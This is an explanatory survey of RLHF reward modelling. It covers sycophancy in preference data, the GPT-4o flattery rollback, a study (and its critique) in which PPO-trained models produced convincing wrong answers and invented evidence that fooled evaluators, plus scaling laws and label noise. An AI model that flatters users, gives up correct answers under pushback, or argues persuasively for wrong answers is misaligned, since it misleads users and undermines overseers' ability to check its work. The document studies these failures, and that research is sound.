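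The researchers tested whether annotators had encouraged this, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. GPT-4 marked how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a logistic regression used those marks to predict which answer the annotator chose. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. The effect was modest, because no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. Still, the preference for agreement is present in the human choices themselves, so it is a shared bias.

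A reward model's small bias toward flattery can matter a great deal when the truth is hard to recognise. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then compared two replies, a flattering one that convincingly agrees and one that corrects the user and explains why. Claude 2's reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the flattering reply higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the flattering reply scored higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. The test was deliberately harsh, because each flattering reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples under a similar reward model.

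Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, but they didn't hold the misconceptions, so they had no personal reason to enjoy hearing them confirmed. The researchers collected five votes per pair and tried majority voting. This helps only where the typical worker is already right, because extra votes on the same question correct individual mistakes but reinforce common ones. For example, if each worker independently picks the truthful reply 60% of the time, a majority of five picks it 68% of the time, but if that rate is 40%, the majority picks it only 32% of the time.

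A finished model's sycophancy comes only partly from the reward model. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly gave biased feedback on users' work and repeated users' mistakes. But sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, and best-of-$n$ selection with the same reward model reduced some forms of it. The reward model also selected fewer sycophantic answers when the researchers put a request for truthfulness at the start of the conversation it was scoring.

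Newer measurements suggest that more of the sycophancy comes from post-training, the stages that follow next-token prediction. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 open checkpoints from five model families. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Post-training includes fine-tuning on example answers as well as preference training, so this result alone doesn't show that the learned reward is the cause.

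Beigi and colleagues come closer to isolating the reward model's effect because they compared the same fine-tuned models before and after PPO. Their reward model was trained on Anthropic's comparisons, the collection Sharma and colleagues sampled. They measured sycophancy by testing whether models held to correct answers when users disagreed. For Llama-2-7B, the sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% before any reward model was involved to 71.8% after PPO, and the two newer models showed similar increases. A KL penalty reduced the rate only to between 52% and 58%.

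All these tests count changes in a model's answers. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that researchers don't measure whether people perceive the behaviour as sycophantic. A model that abandons a correct answer has made an error however people perceive it, but the objection is stronger for tone and praise, which can't be checked against an answer key.

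### Convincing wrong answers

Annotators can reward only the correctness they can check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether PPO makes wrong answers harder to catch. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators each had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, though the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

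The researchers used two learned rewards for the reading task, one trained on general chat comparisons and the other on people's judgments of arguments about reading passages. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

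| Reward used in PPO | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved, before PPO | Wrong answers approved, after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort. In one case, an incorrect program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The trained model's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made them harder to check by reading. In the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence and consistently defended one answer, whereas the starting model sometimes switched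 from defending one answer to defending the other.

The experiment behind these results, which became a standard example of RLHF teaching models to mislead, had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) that the code cut the passages to about 480 tokens before passing them to the policy. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the policy learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time.

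They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they truncated the passage again, Llama 3.1 did little better than chance, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. According to the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that truncation and limited information are part of realistic human evaluation. Many annotators do work under those conditions, but their paper hadn't mentioned either restriction.

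The critique's researchers reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the code truncated about a third of the prompts, but they didn't retrain the model. The finding that people approved more wrong answers from the policies Wen and colleagues trained still stands, but the evidence that a competently built pipeline would produce such policies is now weak. The faulty version illustrates that a judge who never sees the passage can reward only plausibility, so no quantity of that judge's labels will teach a reward model which answers are true.

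### The GPT-4o update

The same kind of failure occurred on a much larger scale in ChatGPT, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

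OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. A fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This change and others had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

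Two new reward signals can together encourage flattery even if neither does so alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering answer loses 1 point on the primary reward and each new signal adds 0.6 points for it. With either signal alone, the answer still loses 0.4 points overall, so training discourages flattery. With both, it gains 0.2 points, and training makes flattery more common. Testing the signals one at a time would not reveal the problem.

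In thumbs ratings, unlike paid annotators' comparisons, the person rating the answer is also the person it flatters. The bias is therefore probably stronger than among Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers, who were judging replies to someone else's misconception. A shortage of data was probably not the problem, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and published neither the weights of the reward signals nor an experiment that removed the thumbs data. The episode is strong evidence that a sycophantic model can pass a major developer's checks, but weaker evidence about which part of the training caused the sycophancy.

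OpenAI's offline tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good, but none of its pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy. People in the small user trial also liked the model. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it shared the bias of the signal that training had just rewarded. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before deployment and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

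### The cost of noticing

Proxy reward keeps rising during overoptimisation, so detecting the problem requires another measurement. Ordinary human comparisons are enough to detect a quirk if they are newly collected. Annotators compare the current policy's answers with those from an earlier checkpoint, and the current policy's win rate falls below 50% if it has become worse.

Small declines are expensive to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the true win rate has dropped to $50\% - \delta$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer needs roughly

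$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2}$$

independent comparisons. That is about 200 for a drop of 10 points and about 2,200 for a drop of 3. Ten checks at the finer resolution would take some 22,000 labels, nearly a quarter of the number in the Reddit summarisation data. Developers can reuse these labels for later training, but they have to pay for them before they know whether anything is wrong.

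When evaluators share the reward model's bias, their judgment of the finished model can give the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more of the trained models' output, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that training had worked. Broad automated judging has the same weakness. In Beigi and colleagues' sycophancy runs, the rate of sycophantic answers doubled after PPO training. Yet GPT-4o preferred the PPO model to the starting model 61% to 63% of the time, and helpfulness scores rose from the 40s to nearly 80.

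A test can expose a shared bias only if its answers don't depend on the same hurried judgment. The correct answers in the reading task came from three to five people per question, working without a time limit. The programming benchmark averages 34 tests per problem, while an evaluator typically wrote two or three. This kind of test costs more per item than a quick comparison, but developers can run it on every new checkpoint without hiring anyone again. However, it catches only the failures that somebody thought to include.

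A detector that reads the model's internal activations would avoid much of this expense, but the one Wen and colleagues tried on their PPO-trained programming model did little better than chance. A similar detector had ranked flawed programs above sound ones 99.3% of the time on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger.

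## How many comparisons does a reward model need, and what does label noise add?

More comparisons reduce a reward model's own errors, but not the biases its annotators share. The errors fall quickly at first, then much more slowly. The number of comparisons worth buying depends on where that slowdown begins and how often the labels are wrong.

### The first few thousand comparisons

Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of different sizes on varying numbers of comparisons labelled by their gold model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance, and optimising a policy against them gained almost no gold reward. Above that threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. The larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold. This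 contradicted some of the researchers' other internal findings, and they say it may be an artefact of this set-up.

A small dataset also means few training steps, so the threshold could have come from too little training rather than too little information. To check, the researchers trained one proxy for four passes over the same comparisons and another for one pass over four times as many. Gold reward rose substantially with the extra data but did not change with the extra passes.

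Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, that training a reward model for more than one pass over the data can help, contrary to the usual advice. They measured benchmark accuracy, whereas Gao and colleagues measured gold reward after optimisation, so the two results are compatible.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, whether the loss came from a larger model or from more data. They found only weak evidence for this. If it is true, a developer can replace some labels with a larger reward model.

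### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues had a formula for how gold reward changes with KL divergence, but no clean one for how it changes with the amount of data. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, arguing that the attainable gain in gold reward grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$ for $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats.

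Their theory uses a simplified world. There is a large pool of possible answers, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability $p$, so $p$ stands for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. In this world, no method of using the labels can beat

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

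$K$ limits the gain to $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations, even with a perfect reward model. The proof relies on the reference policy choosing answers independently of their rewards. An inequality from information theory then bounds the gain by $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and the lowest of these bounds, at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The labels give no information about any other answer, so its expected reward stays at the average. At best, a policy can therefore find the highest-reward answer among those that are both relevant and already compared, and there are at most about $2pM$ of those. The highest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. This calculation overstates how much the labels reveal, because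 it assumes that they give each compared answer's exact reward.

To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair once. For example, 5,000 comparisons are enough to rank 100 answers completely, which takes 4,950 pairs. For each prompt, the policy draws about $e^K$ of the relevant ranked answers at random and picks the best. This is best-of-$n$ with $n = e^K$, and its divergence is at most $K$. The gain is then roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. Taking the square root of $M$ only halves its logarithm, so for large $M$ this gain is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the limit. The theorem assumes that nobody uses early labels to choose later pairs.

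Doubling $p$ has the same effect as doubling the number of comparisons $M$, since $\log(pM) = \log p + \log M$. If $p$ is 1%, 100,000 comparisons count as 1,000.

### How far to optimise

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow as $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. With a smaller budget, the policy doesn't use all the information in the labels. With a larger one, it has no more gold reward to gain and can still exploit the reward model's errors. For best-of-$n$, $n$ should therefore grow in proportion to $M$.

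The rule describes only growth, so a developer cannot use it to decide how many nats to allow. The value of $p$ is unknown in practice, and PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement.

The theory also predicts that further optimisation could make gold reward level off but never fall, a milder result than overoptimisation, if the reward model gave each answer its expected gold reward given all the labels. Expected proxy reward and expected gold reward would then be equal under any policy. Gold reward falls only if the reward model extrapolates wrongly, like the one that kept rewarding length past 200 words.

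The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. With natural logarithms, $\sqrt{\log M}$ is 2.63 for a thousand comparisons, 3.03 for ten thousand, 3.39 for a hundred thousand and 3.72 for a million. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before (about 0.41, 0.36 and 0.32) and costs ten times as much. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons takes 9,000 new labels, while going from 100,000 to a million takes 900,000, so each new label in the later increase adds about 1/125 as much.

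### Testing the law on real reward models

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and sampled 600 answers to each. The gold model labelled 300 separate pairs per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and ran best-of-$n$ on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any $n$.

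Four simple curves, each with two free constants, competed to describe ten of the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies. The share of variance that each explained was:

| Form | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. It does not separate $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ at this size, where the adjusted $p$-value for the difference was 1.000. With noiseless labels and the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better, but the margins were small (0.970 versus 0.963 for the 4-billion-parameter proxy in one test).

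The two forms are hard to tell apart because they have nearly the same shape over this range. If both pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons and are extended to 30 million, plain $\log M$ predicts a further gain equal to 74% of the gain between those points, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicts 59%. Both predictions are discouraging for someone deciding whether to pay for a hundred times as many labels.

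Results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-$n$ with exponential tilting, which applies the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective to a pool of sampled answers. The fit was also good even though the theory assumes normally distributed gold rewards, whereas the actual rewards had a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts the researchers examined.

The curve may not apply directly to a real annotation budget. The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from new prompts rather than from more comparisons. Human datasets usually have far fewer pairs per prompt (InstructGPT's rankings gave 6 to 36), and 300,000 comparisons spread over more prompts might be more useful.

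The experiment also used the gold reward to find the best $n$ for each proxy. A developer with only human labels would have to pay for more judgments to find that $n$. Best-of-8,192 is only about 8 nats from the reference policy, while $\log M$ is 12.6 for the largest dataset. If gold reward was still rising at $n = 8{,}192$ for the best proxies, the cap on $n$ would have flattened the curve too. The experiment did not train any policies with PPO or DPO, and it used no human labels.

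### More data of a different kind

A law in $M$ applies to varying amounts of the same kind of data. Purchased datasets often mix kinds, and then adding data can make the reward model worse. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 human comparisons covering general chat, science, code and 13 languages other than English. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on only the multilingual part (about 8,000 comparisons) scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer correct answers. When trained on the full dataset, it scored 78.5%.

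Models seem to learn different habits from different parts of the data. In RM-Bench, some wrong answers are longer than the right ones. Lengthening the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 24.8 percentage points for the model trained on the English parts and by 6.4 points for the multilingual model.

The quality of the labels can matter more than their number. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, in a category where reward models must distinguish a great answer from a good one. Reward models built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and trained on Anthropic's public comparisons did not exceed 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The same base model trained on HelpSteer2 scored over 80%, although HelpSteer2 has fewer than a tenth as many pairs. HelpSteer2's annotators worked under stricter controls, but the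 dataset also contains answers from newer and better models, so annotator error can't explain all of the difference.

### How often annotators agree

Researchers usually report agreement on graded preferences as a weighted Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 if annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. It penalises opposite strong preferences more than small differences of degree.

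Published values for annotator agreement vary widely, mostly because some describe raw labels and others describe cleaned ones. In HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale, and their raw $\kappa$ was 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar judgments of each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, raised $\kappa$ to 0.843. Removing another 22% of pairs, where the three judgments averaged out to no preference, raised it to 0.878.

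The later dataset has a reported $\kappa$ of 0.890 after similar filtering. This measures the consistency of the published labels and is only weak evidence of how often two people agree. If five people each flip a coin to choose between two answers, at least three of them will always match. If a researcher keeps only those three labels, they agree perfectly but contain no information.

Raw agreement in other collections is lower still. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a $\kappa$ of 0.268 for a dataset with four judgments per pair. It reports 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where preferences come from subtracting the scores annotators gave to individual answers. Agreement was higher, at 0.489, in HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators compared the answers directly.

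The rate at which annotators agree differs from their accuracy. If two annotators each choose the better answer with probability $a$, independently and on equally hard pairs, they agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. Two annotators who are each right 75% of the time agree on only 62.5% of pairs, so their disagreement rate of 37.5% overstates their individual error rate of 25%.

Comparing crowd workers with experts measures label noise more directly. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published error rates of this kind. Crowd workers chose wrongly 19% to 37% of the time on one set of chat questions. Reward models had similar error rates, from about 21% on Reddit summaries to 37% on a set of Meta's conversations.

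### The cost of random errors

Random errors weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose people choose one kind of answer over another with probability $\tfrac12 + g$, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels then flip at random. The recorded labels favour that kind of answer with probability

$$\tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\,g.$$

When a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels flip, the margin that the reward model has to detect is multiplied by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so for weak preferences, recovering the lost precision takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. Moderate noise is tolerable, since the model needs 1.6 times as many labels when 10% flip and 4 times as many when 25% do. The multiple rises to 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%, and it keeps growing without limit as the flip rate approaches 50%.

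Gao, Alon and Metzler found this pattern in trained policies. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and holding helpful conversations. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of the policy's own answers and judged the trained policies, and the researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels. When the noise rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 points lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Policies trained with 45% noise still beat the starting model more than half the time, and only completely random labels made the policy worse than the starting model.

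The three kinds of label noise tested did about the same damage at the same overall rate. One flipped labels uniformly at random, another made mistakes mostly on close pairs, and the third imitated an inaccurate reward model.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports a similar decline on another measure. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%, a DPO-trained policy's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 63.63% to 55.23%. The policy's margin over chance shrank by about 62%, less than the 80% drop in the labels' margin, so training had averaged out part of the noise.

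The logarithmic trend also held with noisy labels. In the noisy version of their experiment, Aouad and colleagues sampled labels from the gold model's Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. Gold reward still rose roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, but the fits were looser, with $R^2$ between 0.947 and 0.963. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted slightly better. These figures describe only the shape of the curve, so noise could still have lowered gold reward substantially.

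Their theorem also covers noisy labels. If every answer takes part in many comparisons, its share of wins settles near the right value, and the ranking becomes almost correct. But the theorem's bound on the loss from a wrong ranking is very loose. When the noise is as large as the spread of gold rewards, the bound drops below one standard deviation only after comparisons among more than $10^{35}$ answers. For realistic datasets the theorem guarantees only a tiny gain, so the evidence for the law under noise comes from the experiment.

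If the law holds, it helps explain why training still works despite so much noise. A rough combination of the two results makes 300,000 comparisons with 40% of labels flipped equivalent to about 12,000 clean ones, which lowers $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 3.55 to 3.06. A small dataset tolerates much less noise. With 10,000 comparisons and 45% noise, the equivalent is 100 clean labels, far fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to begin learning.

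### Cleaning the labels or buying second opinions

Developers can respond to label noise without collecting more labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that a stronger KL penalty did not help and that more dropout, a standard defence against overfitting, made the policy significantly worse. Discarding uncertain pairs worked better. Keeping only pairs on which the gold model was at least 80% confident removed more than half the data but still improved the policy, except when the flips were uniformly random. A 99% threshold removed too much data. However, the filter used the gold model's own confidence, which a developer can only estimate.

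HelpSteer2-Preference kept close pairs but gave them less weight. It multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the annotators' preference, so "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better". This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 91.5% to 92.7% without new labels.

The alternative is to ask more people about each pair. Suppose three independent annotators are each right 75% of the time. All three are right with probability $0.75^3$, or 42%, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25$, also 42%, so their majority is right 84% of the time, at three times the price. With five annotators, the majority would be right 90% of the time.

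For training, that money is usually better spent on new pairs. By the precision rule above, one label that is right 75% of the time carries a weight of $(1 - 2 \times 0.25)^2 = 0.25$, so labels on three different pairs carry 0.75. Three such labels on a single pair give a majority label that is right 84% of the time and carries about 0.47. The new pairs therefore carry about 1.6 times as much weight, not counting the benefit of seeing more prompts.

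Repeat labels are more useful for identifying pairs that people find hard and for building test sets, where a wrong label distorts every later measurement. They are expensive, though. HelpSteer2-Preference used three to five annotators per pair and discarded about 30% of pairs, so each pair that reached training took roughly four to seven judgments. The calculation also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so it does not apply where they share a bias.

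### Disagreement as taste

Annotators sometimes disagree without anyone making a mistake. If 60% of people like short answers and 40% like long ones, a randomly chosen annotator will pick the short answer 60% of the time. With only one label per pair, the data would look the same if everyone preferred short answers but chose wrongly 40% of the time.

Asking annotators to judge the same comparison again can separate differences in taste from random error. An annotator with a settled taste gives the same answer both times, while one who errs at random 40% of the time repeats the first answer only 52% of the time. Real annotators lie somewhere in between. Disagreement is more likely to be error if it disappears when annotators get more time or a chance to check the facts.

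If annotators disagree because some of them make mistakes, the majority choice is the right answer and averaging helps. If they disagree because their tastes differ, training can turn a narrow majority into a near-total one. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry reward difference of about 0.41. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a short answer by $e^{4.05}$, or about 58. A policy that originally wrote short and long answers equally often would then write 58 short ones for each long one, even though 40% of users want long ones. More labels would estimate the 60% more precisely but would not change this outcome.

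What counts as an error also depends on the instructions given to annotators. For the code part of HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on that part did poorly on coding tests that measure only correctness, scoring 54.8% on one. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to value everything the annotators were asked to consider, rather than correctness alone.

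RewardBench 2 includes a category for questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well in this category if it scores every correct colour above every wrong answer, and if the score gaps among correct colours are smaller than the gap between correct and wrong answers. A reward model that scored one correct colour much higher than the others would train a policy to keep naming that colour.

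### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons that it orders correctly. Noise in the test labels distorts this number too. If 75% of the labels are right, a perfect reward model scores 75%, and one that orders 80% of pairs correctly scores 65%. Much of a reward model's measured error can therefore come from wrong test labels.

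Malik and colleagues avoid most of this by using answers they could check. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, mostly new ones written by people. In most categories the reward model must pick the one right answer from four, so random guessing scores 25%. Some prompts contain an instruction that a program can verify, such as "Answer without the letter u". Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

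Accuracy on this benchmark correlated strongly with the quality of answers that the same reward models selected in best-of-$n$, but it was a less reliable predictor of PPO results. Those could get much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, even if the reward model had a high score. A developer who takes the top reward model from the leaderboard may therefore end up with a worse policy than one who uses a lower-scoring reward model from the policy's own lineage.

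One reason for the difference is that best-of-$n$ needs only the order of the scores, while PPO also uses the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses those distances through the reward variance, which is the spread of the scores given to the policy's own answers. Suppose a reward model uses a scale from −1 to 1, but every answer the policy is likely to write scores between 0.500 and 0.502. Even if the model ranks these answers perfectly, each answer's advantage is close to zero, so the updates hardly favour good answers over bad ones.

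Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as reward variance to the power of $-1/3$. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound on training time rises tenfold. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at raising gold reward than one that gets almost every pair wrong, though this proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes gave better results than training on the gold reward because the proxy spread the scores more.

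The same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and similar scores to another's, so its usefulness depends on the policy it trains. This fits Malik and colleagues' result about lineage, but they did not show that variance was the cause. The analysis is also about how fast gold reward rises, and an inaccurate reward model with widely spread scores may raise it quickly at first but still lead to reward hacking later.

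HelpSteer3-Preference trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model against three reward models using RLOO, a relative of PPO without a value model. It then scored the resulting policies on Arena Hard, where a language model judges responses to 500 difficult prompts. JudgeBench is another test of whether a reward model can recognise correct answers.

| Reward model | RM-Bench accuracy | JudgeBench accuracy | Arena Hard score of the trained policy |
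|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| English | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| Older NVIDIA model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The policy had scored 62.4 before this training. The most accurate reward model on RM-Bench produced the weakest of the three policies, and the older reward model produced a stronger one despite lower accuracy on both tests. The reward model wasn't the only difference between the policies, because each trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset. The multilingual reward model gave the least weight to length and formatting. If the Arena Hard judge favors those features, part of the English model's advantage comes from style.

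*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Flaws in that benchmark may be partly responsible. In its mathematics section, the right answers often had a box around the final result and the wrong ones did not, so a reward model could score well by recognising the format. Top models also scored above 95%, where small differences mean little.

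Accuracy still matters, since a reward model that ranks the policy's answers in the wrong order will train the policy in the wrong direction. But measured accuracy depends on which answers are in the test. Razin and colleagues point out that benchmarks contain answers from many different models, whereas during training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. A reward model can therefore score well on a benchmark and still have the drop in accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured on unfamiliar answers.

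## Why do labels go out of date, and how often is the reward model retrained?

Comparisons become less useful as training moves the policy away from the answers that annotators compared, though they do not become false. Developers therefore collect comparisons of newer answers and retrain the reward model. There is good evidence that this helps, but very little about how often to do it.

### A Pong player that stopped trying to score

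The problem of outdated labels appeared in early work on video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. While the policy played, a person or a program compared clips of its recent play, and the system kept refitting a reward model to all the comparisons so far.

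To test whether continuing feedback mattered, the researchers ran a version in which every comparison came from the start of training. In Pong, the reward model sometimes learned only part of what makes play good, so the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. An untrained player rarely scores, so the early clips presumably contained many missed balls and few winning shots.

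The labels in this test came from a program that always chose the clip with the higher game score, so human error can't explain the failure. A shortage of labels can't easily explain it either, because the Atari tests used about 5,500 comparisons, and 3,300 were enough to match or nearly match training on Pong's true score when they were collected throughout the run.

Christiano and colleagues collected labels at a rate inversely proportional to the training time so far, so each doubling of training time brought roughly the same number. For example, about as many labels arrived between steps 10 million and 20 million as between 1 million and 2 million. This schedule gave the reward model a good start and still updated it as the policy reached new situations.

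Human contractors couldn't follow such a schedule exactly. On most games their labels worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often they only matched a set of program labels 40% smaller. The researchers suggest that contractors made mistakes, labeled inconsistently, and worked at uneven rates, and that the uneven rates concentrated their labels on narrow stretches of play.

### Online and offline labels for text

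*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared offline and online label collection for a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 trained with PPO. Labellers picked the best of four samples. In the offline version, all the samples came from the original model. In the online version, labellers kept judging new samples from the policy as it trained, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. Each retraining started from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far.

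This schedule also put most of the labels early. After a fraction $t$ of training, the researchers aimed to have collected a share

$$1 - (1-t)^2$$

of the labels that they planned to add during the run. Halfway through, that share is 75%. They spaced the retrainings equally by number of labels, not by training time, so about half of them fell in the first 30% of the run.

Online collection made no difference for simple tasks. The researchers used 5,000 labels to train models to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred the online model's continuations 50% of the time for cheerfulness and 52% for description.

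Online collection seemed to help with summaries, where the researchers used 60,000 labels. Labellers preferred the online model's summary for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). But training runs varied a lot, and repeating them with human labellers was expensive. On Reddit, the online model trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons with one trained on 30,000, which is hard to explain except by chance. A 64% win rate between two runs therefore suggests that online collection helps but doesn't prove it.

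Newer labels also did not correct a bias that the labellers shared. The online model mostly copied whole sentences from its source, and labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspect that some used copying as a quick check for accuracy. Online collection made this harder to catch in time, because the reward model might already have trained on a poor labeller's work before the quality checks identified that person.

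Ziegler and colleagues concluded that developers should collect labels in batches. A developer labels the current policy's answers, trains a reward model, freezes it while the policy trains, and repeats this with the new policy. This leaves time to check each batch, and a bug in one stage doesn't stop the others. They cite an earlier simulation of dialogue training in which batches worked about as well as continuous collection.

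### Weekly updates at Anthropic

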